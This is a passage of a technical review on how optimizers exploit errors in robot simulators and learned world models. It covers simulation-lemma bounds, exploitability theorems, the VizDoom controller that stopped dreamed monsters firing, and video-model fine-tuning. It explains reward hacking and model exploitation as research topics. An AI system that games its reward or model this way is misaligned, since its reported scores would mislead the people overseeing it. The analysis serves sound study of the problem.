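The study also identifies specific faults in the simulator. Real robots got stuck against each other and against the walls, where simulated ones slid past. Real robots also differ slightly from one another, while the simulated ones were identical, so the swarm's circular paths in simulation became irregular in reality. The neural network controllers may have happened to rely on sliding and circling, in which case the results would reflect friction in this simulator more than flexibility in general.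 The experiment with two design models is some evidence against this, but those models came from the same simulation software and may well have shared its treatment of friction.

Chocolate also benefits from human knowledge, regardless of how many behaviors it can produce. People wrote the parts it combines, and they presumably wrote behaviors that work on e-pucks. The collection of 1,021 controllers fits this explanation. Simulation predicted the real scores of human designs about as well as those of methods that assemble ready-made parts, while for evolved neural networks the typical simulated score was about six times the real one. But human designers also try far fewer candidates than an evolutionary algorithm does, so their results fit the selection effect equally well.

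Two of the algorithms in the 2021 study evolved both a network with 50 weights and one with an extra layer and about 350 weights. The two sizes showed no clear difference on the real robots, whereas the larger networks should have done worse if flexibility alone were to blame. This is not decisive, because all of the networks did so badly that the larger ones had little room to do worse. The classical trade-off is also a less reliable guide than it used to be. Birattari and colleagues base their analogy on findings about neural networks that date mostly from the 1990s, and much larger networks have since generalized well even when they could memorize all their training data.

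These studies only partly separate the effects of search effort and flexibility. Birattari and colleagues varied the effort and kept the network the same, so more effort alone can lower performance on real robots, at least in one task. Comparisons with Chocolate fix the budget of simulation runs but change the controller's flexibility, the search algorithm and the amount of human knowledge together. None of the studies tested both a restricted and a flexible method on robots at several budgets.

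The simple formula for the winner's error suggests that such an experiment might find that flexibility matters more than effort, at least if errors are roughly normal. Effort changes the number of candidates, which has a weak effect, while flexibility plausibly changes σ, the spread of errors among the controllers that the search can reach. Doubling σ doubles the winner's error. Doubling the error by search alone would mean going from 1,000 candidates to more than a billion. Restricting what a controller can do should therefore reduce the gap much more than stopping the search early. If errors are more like the rare bug, stopping early could matter just as much, because a fairly small increase in effort can take the search from probably missing the bug to almost certainly finding it.

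## How accurate must a model be to prevent exploitation?

A model rules out exploitation completely only if it ranks policies in the same order as their real performance, which an imperfect model almost never does. Ruling out large losses is easier, but the accuracy required rises steeply with how far ahead the optimizer plans. Both results are theorems about simplified decision problems, and their conditions are hard to check for a real simulator.

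### How one-step errors compound

The learner in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) builds a model from its own experience, estimating probabilities by counting what follows each action in each state. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it treats that state as known and relies on its estimates there when planning. To work out how often is enough, Kearns and Singh proved the Simulation Lemma: if every transition probability and reward in a model is close enough to its true value, then every policy's return in the model is close to its return in reality.

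The lemma now usually takes a slightly different form. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and that the model has them right, so only its dynamics are wrong. Let δ be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in whichever state and action it handles worst:

δ = ½ max Σ |T(s′|s, a) − T̂(s′|s, a)|

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum over all states and actions. If a wheel really slips 3% of the time in some situation and the model never lets it slip, δ is at least 0.03. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that an optimizer counts rewards. Then for every policy

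|J_T(π) − J_T̂(π)| ≤ γδh²

The horizon is squared because the model can send the policy to a wrong state at any of about h steps, and each mistake can make the rewards wrong for about h later steps. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible return is 100. A δ of 0.001 can then shift a policy's return by up to 9.9.

At δ = 0.02 the formula allows an error of 198, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked how far the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This gives

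|J_T(π) − J_T̂(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

The new bound is 66 at δ = 0.02 and 9.0 at δ = 0.001. Nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed two worlds whose scores differ by exactly the bound.

The bound holds for every policy, so more search cannot find a policy that violates it. The policy that scores best in the model therefore falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, which is 18 out of 100 when δ is 0.001 and h is 100.

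### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

An optimizer only compares scores. If a model undervalued every policy by 20 points, its predictions would be poor but the optimizer would still choose the right policy. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define exploitation by ranking. Given a reward function and a set of policies, T and T̂ are exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

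J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π)

A pair of models is exploitable if it has a value inversion, meaning two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Two kinds of pair obviously have none: those in which one model is trivial, giving every policy the same score, and those in which the models are equivalent, ranking all policies identically. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every other pair is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. In an open subset, any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the subset.

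The proof can be pictured as two landscapes over the same map, one for reality and one for the model. Each point on the map is a policy, and the height of the ground there is the policy's score. The gradient at each point is the direction of steepest ascent. If the two gradients point in different directions anywhere, some path through that point leads uphill in reality and downhill in the model. Short steps forward and back along that path lead to two policies, and the forward one scores higher in reality but lower in the model.

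To prevent exploitation, the gradients of the two models' fitness landscapes would have to point the same way everywhere. The landscapes' contour lines would then coincide, and any change that increased fitness in one would increase it in the other. But policies would then have the same ranking under both models, so the models would be equivalent.

Restricting the search to a small region of policies does not rule out exploitation. In a finite decision problem, a policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if two models' contour lines match in one small patch, they match everywhere. Two non-trivial models that rank even one pair of policies differently must therefore rank some pair differently within every patch. The theorem still holds if the optimizer searches only policies within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

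But the theorem doesn't cover many practical controllers. A neural network with 50 weights cannot adjust its behavior independently in thousands of states, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset of the space of all policies. The local half of the argument still applies. If some change to the weights raises one score and lowers the other, the controllers before and after the change are an inverted pair. The network could avoid having such pairs only if the gradients of the two scores lined up at every setting of its weights, which seems unlikely for a simulator with real errors.

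### Reward functions and finite sets of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues had already proved the matching theorem for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, this reward becomes hackable too, because cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen but is worth half as much to the owner.

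Their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward function, so that doubling every reward doubles the return. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because their effects compound at every step, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the argument about gradients, which also yields the theorem about rewards as a special case.

The parallel between reward functions and transition models does not hold for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is a second reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first and never ranks two policies in the opposite order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this result needs a small extra condition. There is no matching guarantee for transition models, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that exploitation "persists even in finite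 policy sets".

Their counterexample supports a weaker claim. Whatever the dynamics, one of its three policies earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every transition model ranks these policies the same way, so none of the models is exploitable. The guarantee fails here only because errors in a model cannot change the ranking.

A short list of policies is much safer for a designer than an open set. If the real scores of two policies differ by more than twice Lobel and Parr's bound, the model must rank them correctly, so an accurate enough model will correctly rank a whole list whose scores are clearly separated. In an open set, neighboring policies can have scores as close as you like, so no fixed level of accuracy guarantees a correct ranking. Controllers stored on a computer do come from a finite list, since their numbers have limited precision,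 but the list is so long that this helps little.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

An inversion between two nearly equal policies does little harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore call a pair of models ε-exploitable only if some policy beats another by more than ε in reality and loses to it by more than ε in the model. For that to happen, the errors in the two policies' scores must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one score must be wrong by more than ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is no larger than ε, this is impossible. Solving for the horizon gives

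H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here ε is the largest inversion the designer will tolerate, in units of the maximum reward per step, and δ is still the model's worst one-step error. The safe horizon H is the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is then safe for 11 steps and one with δ = 0.0001 for 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

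This poor return on accuracy partly reflects the fixed tolerance. One step's reward is 9% of the maximum return at 11 steps but only 1% at 101, so the standard gets stricter as the horizon grows. If the designer instead tolerates inversions of up to 10% of the maximum return, the same bound gives a horizon that grows almost in proportion to accuracy:

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10% of maximum return |
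|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula is exact in the worst case. For example, a robot might earn 1 per step until its rewards permanently stop. Button A is harmless, but each press of button B has a 1% chance of ending the rewards. The model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A actually earns 11 and always pressing B earns 10, but the model reverses these scores, so the inversion is 1. With a horizon of 101, the same 1% error produces an inversion of 50.5, half the maximum return.

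The early robot experiments would have needed a very accurate simulator to get a guarantee like this. Jakobi and colleagues' simulated trials ran for 200 steps. Lobel and Parr also give a bound for fixed-length trials without discounting. For 200 steps, that bound requires a δ of about one in 900 to keep the error in every controller's score within 10% of the maximum score, and about one in 20,000 to keep it within one step's reward.

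### The trouble with a worst case

Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, a single badly modelled situation can determine it. For example, if the simulator always mishandled the collisions behind Sims's jumping creatures, δ was 1 and the safe horizon was 1 + ε, however well the simulator handled everything else. Such a short horizon was justified there because evolution did find the collision bug. But the horizon would be just as short for a bug that no controller ever triggered.

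A limit on a model's average error is easier to meet than a limit on its worst error. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) starts from an exact identity: the error in a policy's predicted return equals h times the average one-step error over the states and actions the policy visits, with each error measured by its effect on predicted return. Errors in states the policy never reaches add nothing. But optimization changes which states a policy visits, so tests on earlier policies measure the average error only for those policies. An optimizer will steer new policies toward errors that raise their predicted return.

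The maximum would avoid this problem, but establishing it takes an enormous amount of data. To be 95% confident that an outcome missing from the model has a probability below 0.0001, a tester has to try the same action in the same state about 30,000 times without seeing that outcome. With 1,000 states and four actions, that makes 120 million trials. The guarantee that Kearns and Singh proved for their learner requires even more data as problems grow, because the number of visits needed to each state rises with the fourth power of the number of states.

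Physical robots have infinitely many possible states, and δ is not a sensible measure for them because it depends on whether the prediction and the real outcome overlap and ignores how far apart they are. If the simulator predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 100 mm and it stops at 100.1 mm, δ is 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, recommended the Wasserstein distance instead, which grows with how far the predictions are from the truth.

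Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a simulation lemma along these lines for continuous, deterministic dynamics. If the rewards are right, the error in return is at most a constant times the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. The lemma requires that

γ L_f (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_f limits how much one step can magnify a small difference between two states, and L_π limits how strongly the policy's actions respond to such a difference. With γ = 0.99 and a sluggish policy with L_π = 0.1, L_f has to be below 0.92, so small differences must shrink at every step. Collisions tend to do the opposite, because a fraction of a millimeter can decide whether two parts hit each other at all. Several of the exploits in evolved robots depended on contacts, where this condition is least likely to hold. Timor and colleagues leave the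 case where it fails as an open problem.

The exploitability theorem also covers only finite decision problems. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous ones to future work, but the local half of their argument depends mainly on scores changing smoothly with the policy, so it would be surprising if continuous problems were generally exempt.

### Does the optimizer reach the inversion?

An optimizer may never come near an inverted pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability, as they define it, is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition counts a pair even if no search would find one of its policies. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, however badly its reward function undervalues doing so.

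*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical test for rewards. Optimizing a stand-in reward fails the test if it leaves the true reward lower than a reference policy would have earned. The same test makes sense for world models. Hasselmann and colleagues' evolved networks narrowly pass on real robots when the reference is a random walk. In Birattari and colleagues' experiment, the search after iteration 64 fails when compared with the networks from that iteration.

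Inversions can also be much smaller than the bounds allow. Timor and colleagues found that their lemma held in all 525 small problems they checked, but the bound was typically about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases, the error came within about 0.1% of the bound. These checks used fixed policies, whereas an optimizer would favor policies whose scores were unusually wrong.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest inversion for two exploitable pairs of models in a three-state problem. The maximum return was 10, and the policies differed only in how often they chose one of two actions. The largest inversion was 0.66 for the pair with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for the pair with δ = 0.64, so a lower δ does not always mean less exploitation, even though it improves the guarantee.

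Ariq and Ahmad measured inversions in models learned from data. They trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running with a "cheetah" body and walking with a two-legged body, and treated the physics simulator as reality. The rank correlations they reported suggest that the learned models ordered about 98% of pairs of policies correctly for the cheetah and 90% for the walker. Both figures are far better than the 47% for a simulator of robot swarms, though most of the swarm controllers had already scored well in that simulator.

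Such good rankings are possible partly because many policies share the same errors, which cancel when an optimizer compares two policies. For the walker, 4.4% of policy pairs from the same training run were ranked in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports similarly uniform errors across planners. Each planner overestimated its plans' returns by about 2, and there was no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model more than a planner that sampled plans at random.

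Ariq and Ahmad then took ten policies per task and trained each for another 500 gradient steps inside the frozen model. The inversion rate was 30% for the cheetah and 20% for the walker, and real returns fell by an average of 22 and 29 points, respectively. Predicted returns also fell, by an average of 5 and 17 points, so the extra training usually didn't help even inside the model, and Ariq and Ahmad do not regard this as systematic exploitation. One cheetah policy came much closer to exploitation. Its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9, while its real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0.

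## What happens when the world model is learned from data?

Optimizers exploit learned world models too. In the best-known case, an evolved game player found a way to keep its enemies from shooting that worked only inside a neural network's imitation of the game. Yet several robots have improved at real tasks after training inside learned models. The harm from exploitation seems to depend largely on whether the model's data cover the situations the policy reaches during training, and on how long the policy trains before anyone collects new data.

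### The training loop

Model-based reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. Collect data. A policy acts in the real world while a log records each state, each action and what happened next.
2. Fit the dynamics. Training adjusts a neural network until its predictions match the log.
3. Optimize inside the model. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next state, the policy responds to that prediction, and so on. Researchers call such an imagined sequence a rollout. The optimizer changes the policy so that its rollouts score higher.
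4. Redeploy. The new policy acts in the real world, which supplies data for the next round.

In offline reinforcement learning the data come from a fixed collection, so the loop stops after step 3 and nothing corrects the model's mistakes.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this loop to improve vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The starting policy made 1,500 attempts at a set of ten tasks. A video generator with about five billion parameters learned from the recordings to predict what the camera would show after each action, and the policy trained on the predicted video. The improved policy then made 1,000 more attempts, which were used to train the video model a second time. In most of these experiments, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks called LIBERO stood in for the real world,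 but Jiang and colleagues also tested two physical arms.

### Where a learned model goes wrong

A physics engine's errors come from the equations and arithmetic its programmers chose. For example, the Euler method in Karl Sims's simulator could add energy to any part that moved fast enough, and recorded motion data would not have changed that. A learned model generalizes from recorded examples instead of using built-in equations for motion or contact, so its predictions tend to be good where it has many examples and can be very bad where it has few.

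Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PlayWorld* with a robot arm that handled blocks, towels, a bowl and a toy bear. They trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through a task successfully. They trained another on six hours of "robot play", in which an AI system suggested tasks for the arm to try without supervision, often clumsily. They then compared each model's predictions with more than 500 real clips, using a measure of visual difference on which lower is better. On successful attempts the two models did about equally well, scoring 0.084 for demonstrations and 0.082 for play. On missed grasps, which are rare in demonstrations, the play model did better, scoring 0.066 against 0.080.

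The most common error in the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success", Yin and colleagues' term for a predicted video that shows a task succeeding when the real attempt failed. This error is easy to exploit because a grasp that would miss in reality can earn the same reward in the model as one that works.

Two things make the model's errors worse during training. A video model bases each prediction on its own earlier predictions, so a small mistake early in a rollout can grow into a large one. Also, as the policy improves, it does things that are rare in the model's data, which came from an earlier policy.

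Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of the second problem by varying where the model's data came from. Averaged over two sets of tasks in LIBERO, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. After training inside the model, success rates were:

| Attempts used to train the video model | Success after training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
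| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 attempts added 1.7 points when they came from the starting policy and 6.7 when they came from the improved one. Jiang and colleagues give no error bars, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, but their training curves fit the same explanation. Before the video model received the new data, success in imagined rollouts could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterward, the gap narrowed. *WoVR+* (2026), a successor for robots with several cameras, keeps the same general approach.

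A physics engine does not go out of date in this way. Evolution may find its errors, but they were there from the start, and a programmer can fix them in the code.

### The monsters that never fired

The clearest link between evolutionary robotics and learned models is an experiment in which evolution optimized a controller against a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, used VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom made for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

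Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network took those numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far, and learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. With these predictions, the second network could replace the game. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, calls this simulated game a dream.

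The two networks together had about six million parameters, while the controller had only 1,088. The controller multiplied the 64 numbers and the second network's memory by a set of weights to produce an action. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, tuned these weights so that the controller would survive as long as possible in the dream.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned model from firing any fireballs during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These movements have no such effect in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

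Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested that the controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the dream network's memory. They compared this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. Such access may make exploits easier to find, but it isn't necessary, since Sims's swimming creatures exploited their simulator without it.

To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted how random the dream was. Their network did not predict one definite next frame. It gave probabilities for several possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the dream drew one of them at random. A setting called the temperature controlled the draw. At 1 the dream followed the probabilities that the network had learned, below 1 it favored the likeliest outcomes, and above 1 it made unlikely outcomes more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and played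 100 rounds of the actual game with each:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the actual game, so the controllers with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful for playing it.

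The lowest temperature has the largest gap, but it is a poor example of exploitation. *World Models* explains that at 0.10 the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so evolution had nothing to select for. In the exploitability theorem's terms, this dream was close to a trivial model. The early controller that extinguished fireballs is a better example, because its score depended on moving in a particular way.

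The best controller evolved at a temperature of 1.15, and it scored higher in the actual game than in the dream. A temperature of 1 reproduces what the network learned, so making the dream less faithful seems to have produced a better controller. The evidence for this is limited, because the ± figures measure how much scores varied between rounds, not how much the results would change if evolution ran again at the same temperature.

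Raising the temperature made the learned model harder to exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber still needed scores from the actual game to know how much randomness was enough. Dream scores alone would have led them to choose a temperature of 0.10 instead of 1.15.

### Robots that trained on imagined video

Yin and colleagues used the video model to improve real robot policies. They started with diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. These policies had learned from only five to ten demonstrations. They left the policy unchanged and trained a small network to choose the starting noise. The network's reward came from another learned model, which estimated the robot's progress on its task from predicted frames.

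Fine-tuning policies in the video model trained on robot play raised their success rates on the real robot by up to 65%. Yin and colleagues describe this gain in one place as relative to the policy before fine-tuning, and in another as relative to fine-tuning in a baseline video model. They present two tasks, and they tested each version of a policy in 20 trials on the robot.

Fine-tuning inside the baseline model, which had learned from demonstrations, went less well. The policy exploited failures that the model did not detect, training became unstable, and real-world success fell. Several baseline policies partly collapsed into actions that were senseless in reality but earned high rewards in the model. The small network could only steer an existing policy, which limits what an optimizer can do, but this evidently did not prevent exploitation. The quality of the video model probably mattered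 more.

Surprisingly, Yin and colleagues also report that policies from these exploitative runs often worked well on the real robot. They suggest that training can teach a policy both useful behavior and bad habits, and that the bad habits may do little harm if they apply only to situations that arise in the model. For example, video models sometimes duplicate an object when the robot grasps it. A policy may learn to reach for the duplicate, but this does no harm if no duplicate ever appears in reality. In VizDoom, the exploit affected situations that did arise in the actual game, because the controller relied on putting out fireballs that it should have dodged. The explanation is plausible, but Yin and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and do not count how many runs transferred well.

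They also found that fine-tuning for too long could lower real-world success while the policy still appeared to improve in the model. They recommend stopping early, using real trials to decide when. Birattari and colleagues had found much the same with evolved robot swarms.

The physical tests in *WoVR* are larger, with 90 trials for each method on each of two robot arms. Jiang and colleagues compared their system with WMPO, an earlier method that uses a video model as a drop-in simulator without special protection against its errors:

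| Robot arm | Before training | WMPO | *WoVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO helped on the Franka arm even without protection against exploitation. On the less precise Piper arm, it added three successes in 90 trials, which could easily be luck. *WoVR* did better on both arms, but it also used a different video model, so it is unclear how much of its lead over WMPO came from reducing exploitation.

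In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 200 steps inside video world models that they never updated. Average success in LIBERO rose from 48.7% to between 56.8% and 63.7%, depending on the method. The best method reduced the reward for rollouts that looked unreliable. On a physical G1 humanoid, it raised success from 67.5% to 80.0%, but that is only five more successes in 40 trials.

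A fixed learned model can therefore be useful for a while. None of these experiments fully separates errors in the predicted video from errors in judging it, because a second network usually classifies whether the imagined attempt succeeded. An optimizer can score well when the video wrongly shows success, or when it accurately shows a failure that the second network classifies as success. Only the first case is an error in the learned dynamics.

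### Ranking policies and improving them

Researchers can also use a world model to predict which of several finished policies will work best on the robot, without changing the policies to score well in the model. Learned video models have become fairly good at these predictions.

Yin and colleagues tested 18 policies of varying quality, each in 50 imagined trials and 20 real ones. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88. Some of that correlation may come from the policies having different tasks, because a model can predict low success rates on hard tasks without being good at comparing policies for the same task.

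In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) avoided this problem by testing every policy on the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The team adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would show. It compared eight versions of a robot policy and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole project. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

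The team also used a measure similar to a count of value inversions weighted by size. For each item in a ranking, it finds the largest real difference in success rate that the model reversed, then averages these differences. In one test, the team kept the policy fixed and changed the background, added small or large distracting objects, or gave the robot an unfamiliar object to handle. The measure came to 0.06, so the largest reversed difference averaged six percentage points.

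Under the simple assumptions discussed earlier, it would be safe to optimize against a model that ranks policies this well, because a fixed share of the winner's predicted lead would be real. That share equals the square of the correlation between predicted and real scores, so a correlation of 0.88 gives about 77%.

But the assumptions also require the video model to make the same kind of errors on new policies as on the tested ones. The policies in both studies learned mainly by imitating human operators. They could not adapt to the video model, so any errors in their favor were accidental. Optimizing a policy against the model selects for such errors. Eight or 18 existing policies may well not trigger a rare, badly wrong prediction, even if thousands of training steps would produce a policy that does.

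Earlier results suggest that this difference matters. Inversions became more common in Ariq and Ahmad's learned models after policies had trained further inside them. Ligot and Birattari's pseudo-reality lost its advantage in prediction once controllers were designed on it.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin and colleagues used the same kinds of models to rank policies and to improve them. The model trained on robot play was better for both purposes than the models trained on human data. Good rankings are therefore some evidence that a model will support a moderate amount of optimization, but they do not establish how much. To find that out, researchers would have to include policies trained inside the model in the ranking, and repeat the test as training continued.

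The Gemini Robotics Team also searched for failures by adding hazards to predicted scenes and looking for unsafe behavior. This search changes the scenes but not the policy. If it exploits an error in the video model, the result is a false alarm, which a real test can expose. The team reproduced some of the unsafe behaviors on real robots. But the search cannot show that a policy is safe, because the model may wrongly predict that a dangerous action will be harmless.

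### Failures and successes that exploitation does not explain

Some systems that optimize inside learned models show little sign of exploitation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) used a planner that simulates a short sequence of actions in its learned model, carries out only the first, observes the real result and plans again. They checked for exploitation on one task, in which a two-link robot has to swing itself upright. Predicted returns were quite close to actual returns across three training runs, with ten test episodes each.

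Spieler and Behnke tentatively attribute this to short predictions and constant replanning. A short rollout gives errors less time to accumulate, and each new observation replaces an imagined state with a real one. The planner also searches very little. It considers five action sequences and improves each one once, which takes 75 predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for two older planners. Total optimization was larger than these numbers suggest, because the policy that proposes the sequences had also trained inside the model, but the model kept receiving new data. In other experiments, planning further ahead or improving the sequences more times sometimes lowered performance, which Spieler and Behnke suspect was due to inaccurate models.

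Short rollouts can also cause a failure that looks like model exploitation but has a different source. Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates all the future reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. They update it with the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next.

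In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) noticed that when every rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after a fixed number of steps, some states can appear only at the last step. Because no rollout continues from these states, training never corrects their estimated values, but it still uses them to update the values of other states. If one of these estimates is too high, the policy moves toward that state, and the overestimate spreads.

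To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. A leading method's scores fell by 84% or more on five of nine standard datasets, although they should have risen if model errors had been the only problem. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the score dropped from 112.6 to 6.1. The rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones, but the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of about 100 million could have justified them. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem.

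These failures cannot be model exploitation, because a perfect model has no errors to exploit. Sims and colleagues conclude that researchers had blamed inaccurate dynamics for many offline failures that came from cutting rollouts short. They argue that penalties for uncertain predictions had helped partly by accident, because uncertain states tend to lie at the edge of what short rollouts can reach.

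The argument from Sims and colleagues does not explain the other cases. Learned models are unusually accurate on the standard benchmarks, and Sims and colleagues treat errors in the dynamics as a separate problem that can matter elsewhere. The VizDoom controller had no value function, since evolution scored it on how long it survived, and the optimization algorithm in *WoVR* does not use one either. In the edge-of-reach failure, as in model exploitation, the optimizer favored errors in a learned estimate because they raised its score. It could still exploit the value function when the learned model was replaced with a perfect one.

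The strongest evidence that training inside a fixed model can work comes from the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a long series of steps. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an agent called Dreamer learned to do this while playing the game, so new experience could correct its model whenever the policy moved somewhere unfamiliar. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that its successor, Dreamer 4, was the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recorded data, with no new experience to correct its model, and that it did better than agents that copied recorded actions. Dreamer 4 may still have exploited some errors in its model, since success in the game does not show how much higher its imagined scores were than its real ones, but any exploitation was too limited to cancel out what it had learned.

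## Does randomizing unreliable details stop exploitation?

Randomizing the details that a simulator gets wrong can stop controllers from relying on them, and roboticists now do it routinely. It does not help with errors that stay the same in every randomized version. Someone also has to know or guess which details are unreliable.

### A maze without a junction

Jakobi argued in 1997 that a simulator has to be accurate only about the features a controller relies on. If a designer can force controllers to rely on a few features that are easy to model, the rest of the simulation can be as inaccurate as the designer likes. He called such simulators minimal simulations.

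To build such a simulation, the designer first picks the features the task needs and models them roughly. The program will also need some features that have no basis in reality in order to run. The designer varies these so widely from trial to trial that any controller relying on them will often fail. The designer also varies the features the task needs, but only slightly, so that successful controllers can tolerate small inaccuracies. The variation has to come between trials because a controller can also rely on noise at a constant level, as did the Khepera that needed doubled noise to reach its lamp.

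Jakobi tried this with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drives up a corridor and passes a lamp on its left or right. At the junction, it has to turn toward the side the lamp was on, which it must remember because the lamp is now behind it.

The simulation represented the T-maze as two separate straight corridors. A Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze the robot senses only a straight corridor. Simulating a straight corridor took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Once the simulated robot had driven far enough down the first corridor, the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. The robot then faced a wall with open space to either side, as it would at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it, where a real maze has the opening it came through.

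A controller might have learned to steer by that false wall. To prevent this, the program made up the sensor readings for the stretch of wall around the missing opening. The readings were as high as possible in some trials, low in others, and random in others. The program also varied the corridor width from 13 to 23 cm, the robot's starting angle, and the length of the first corridor. Small random changes to the wheel speeds and the sensors' response allowed for inaccuracies in the corridor model itself.

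The evolutionary run simulated the equivalent of 17 months of driving in about four hours. Jakobi then put one of the evolved networks on a real Khepera and ran it through a real T-maze 60 times, at three corridor widths. It turned the correct way every time, even in an 11 cm corridor, narrower than any in the simulation. All 60 trials used the same network, so they are better evidence of that network's reliability than of how often the method succeeds.

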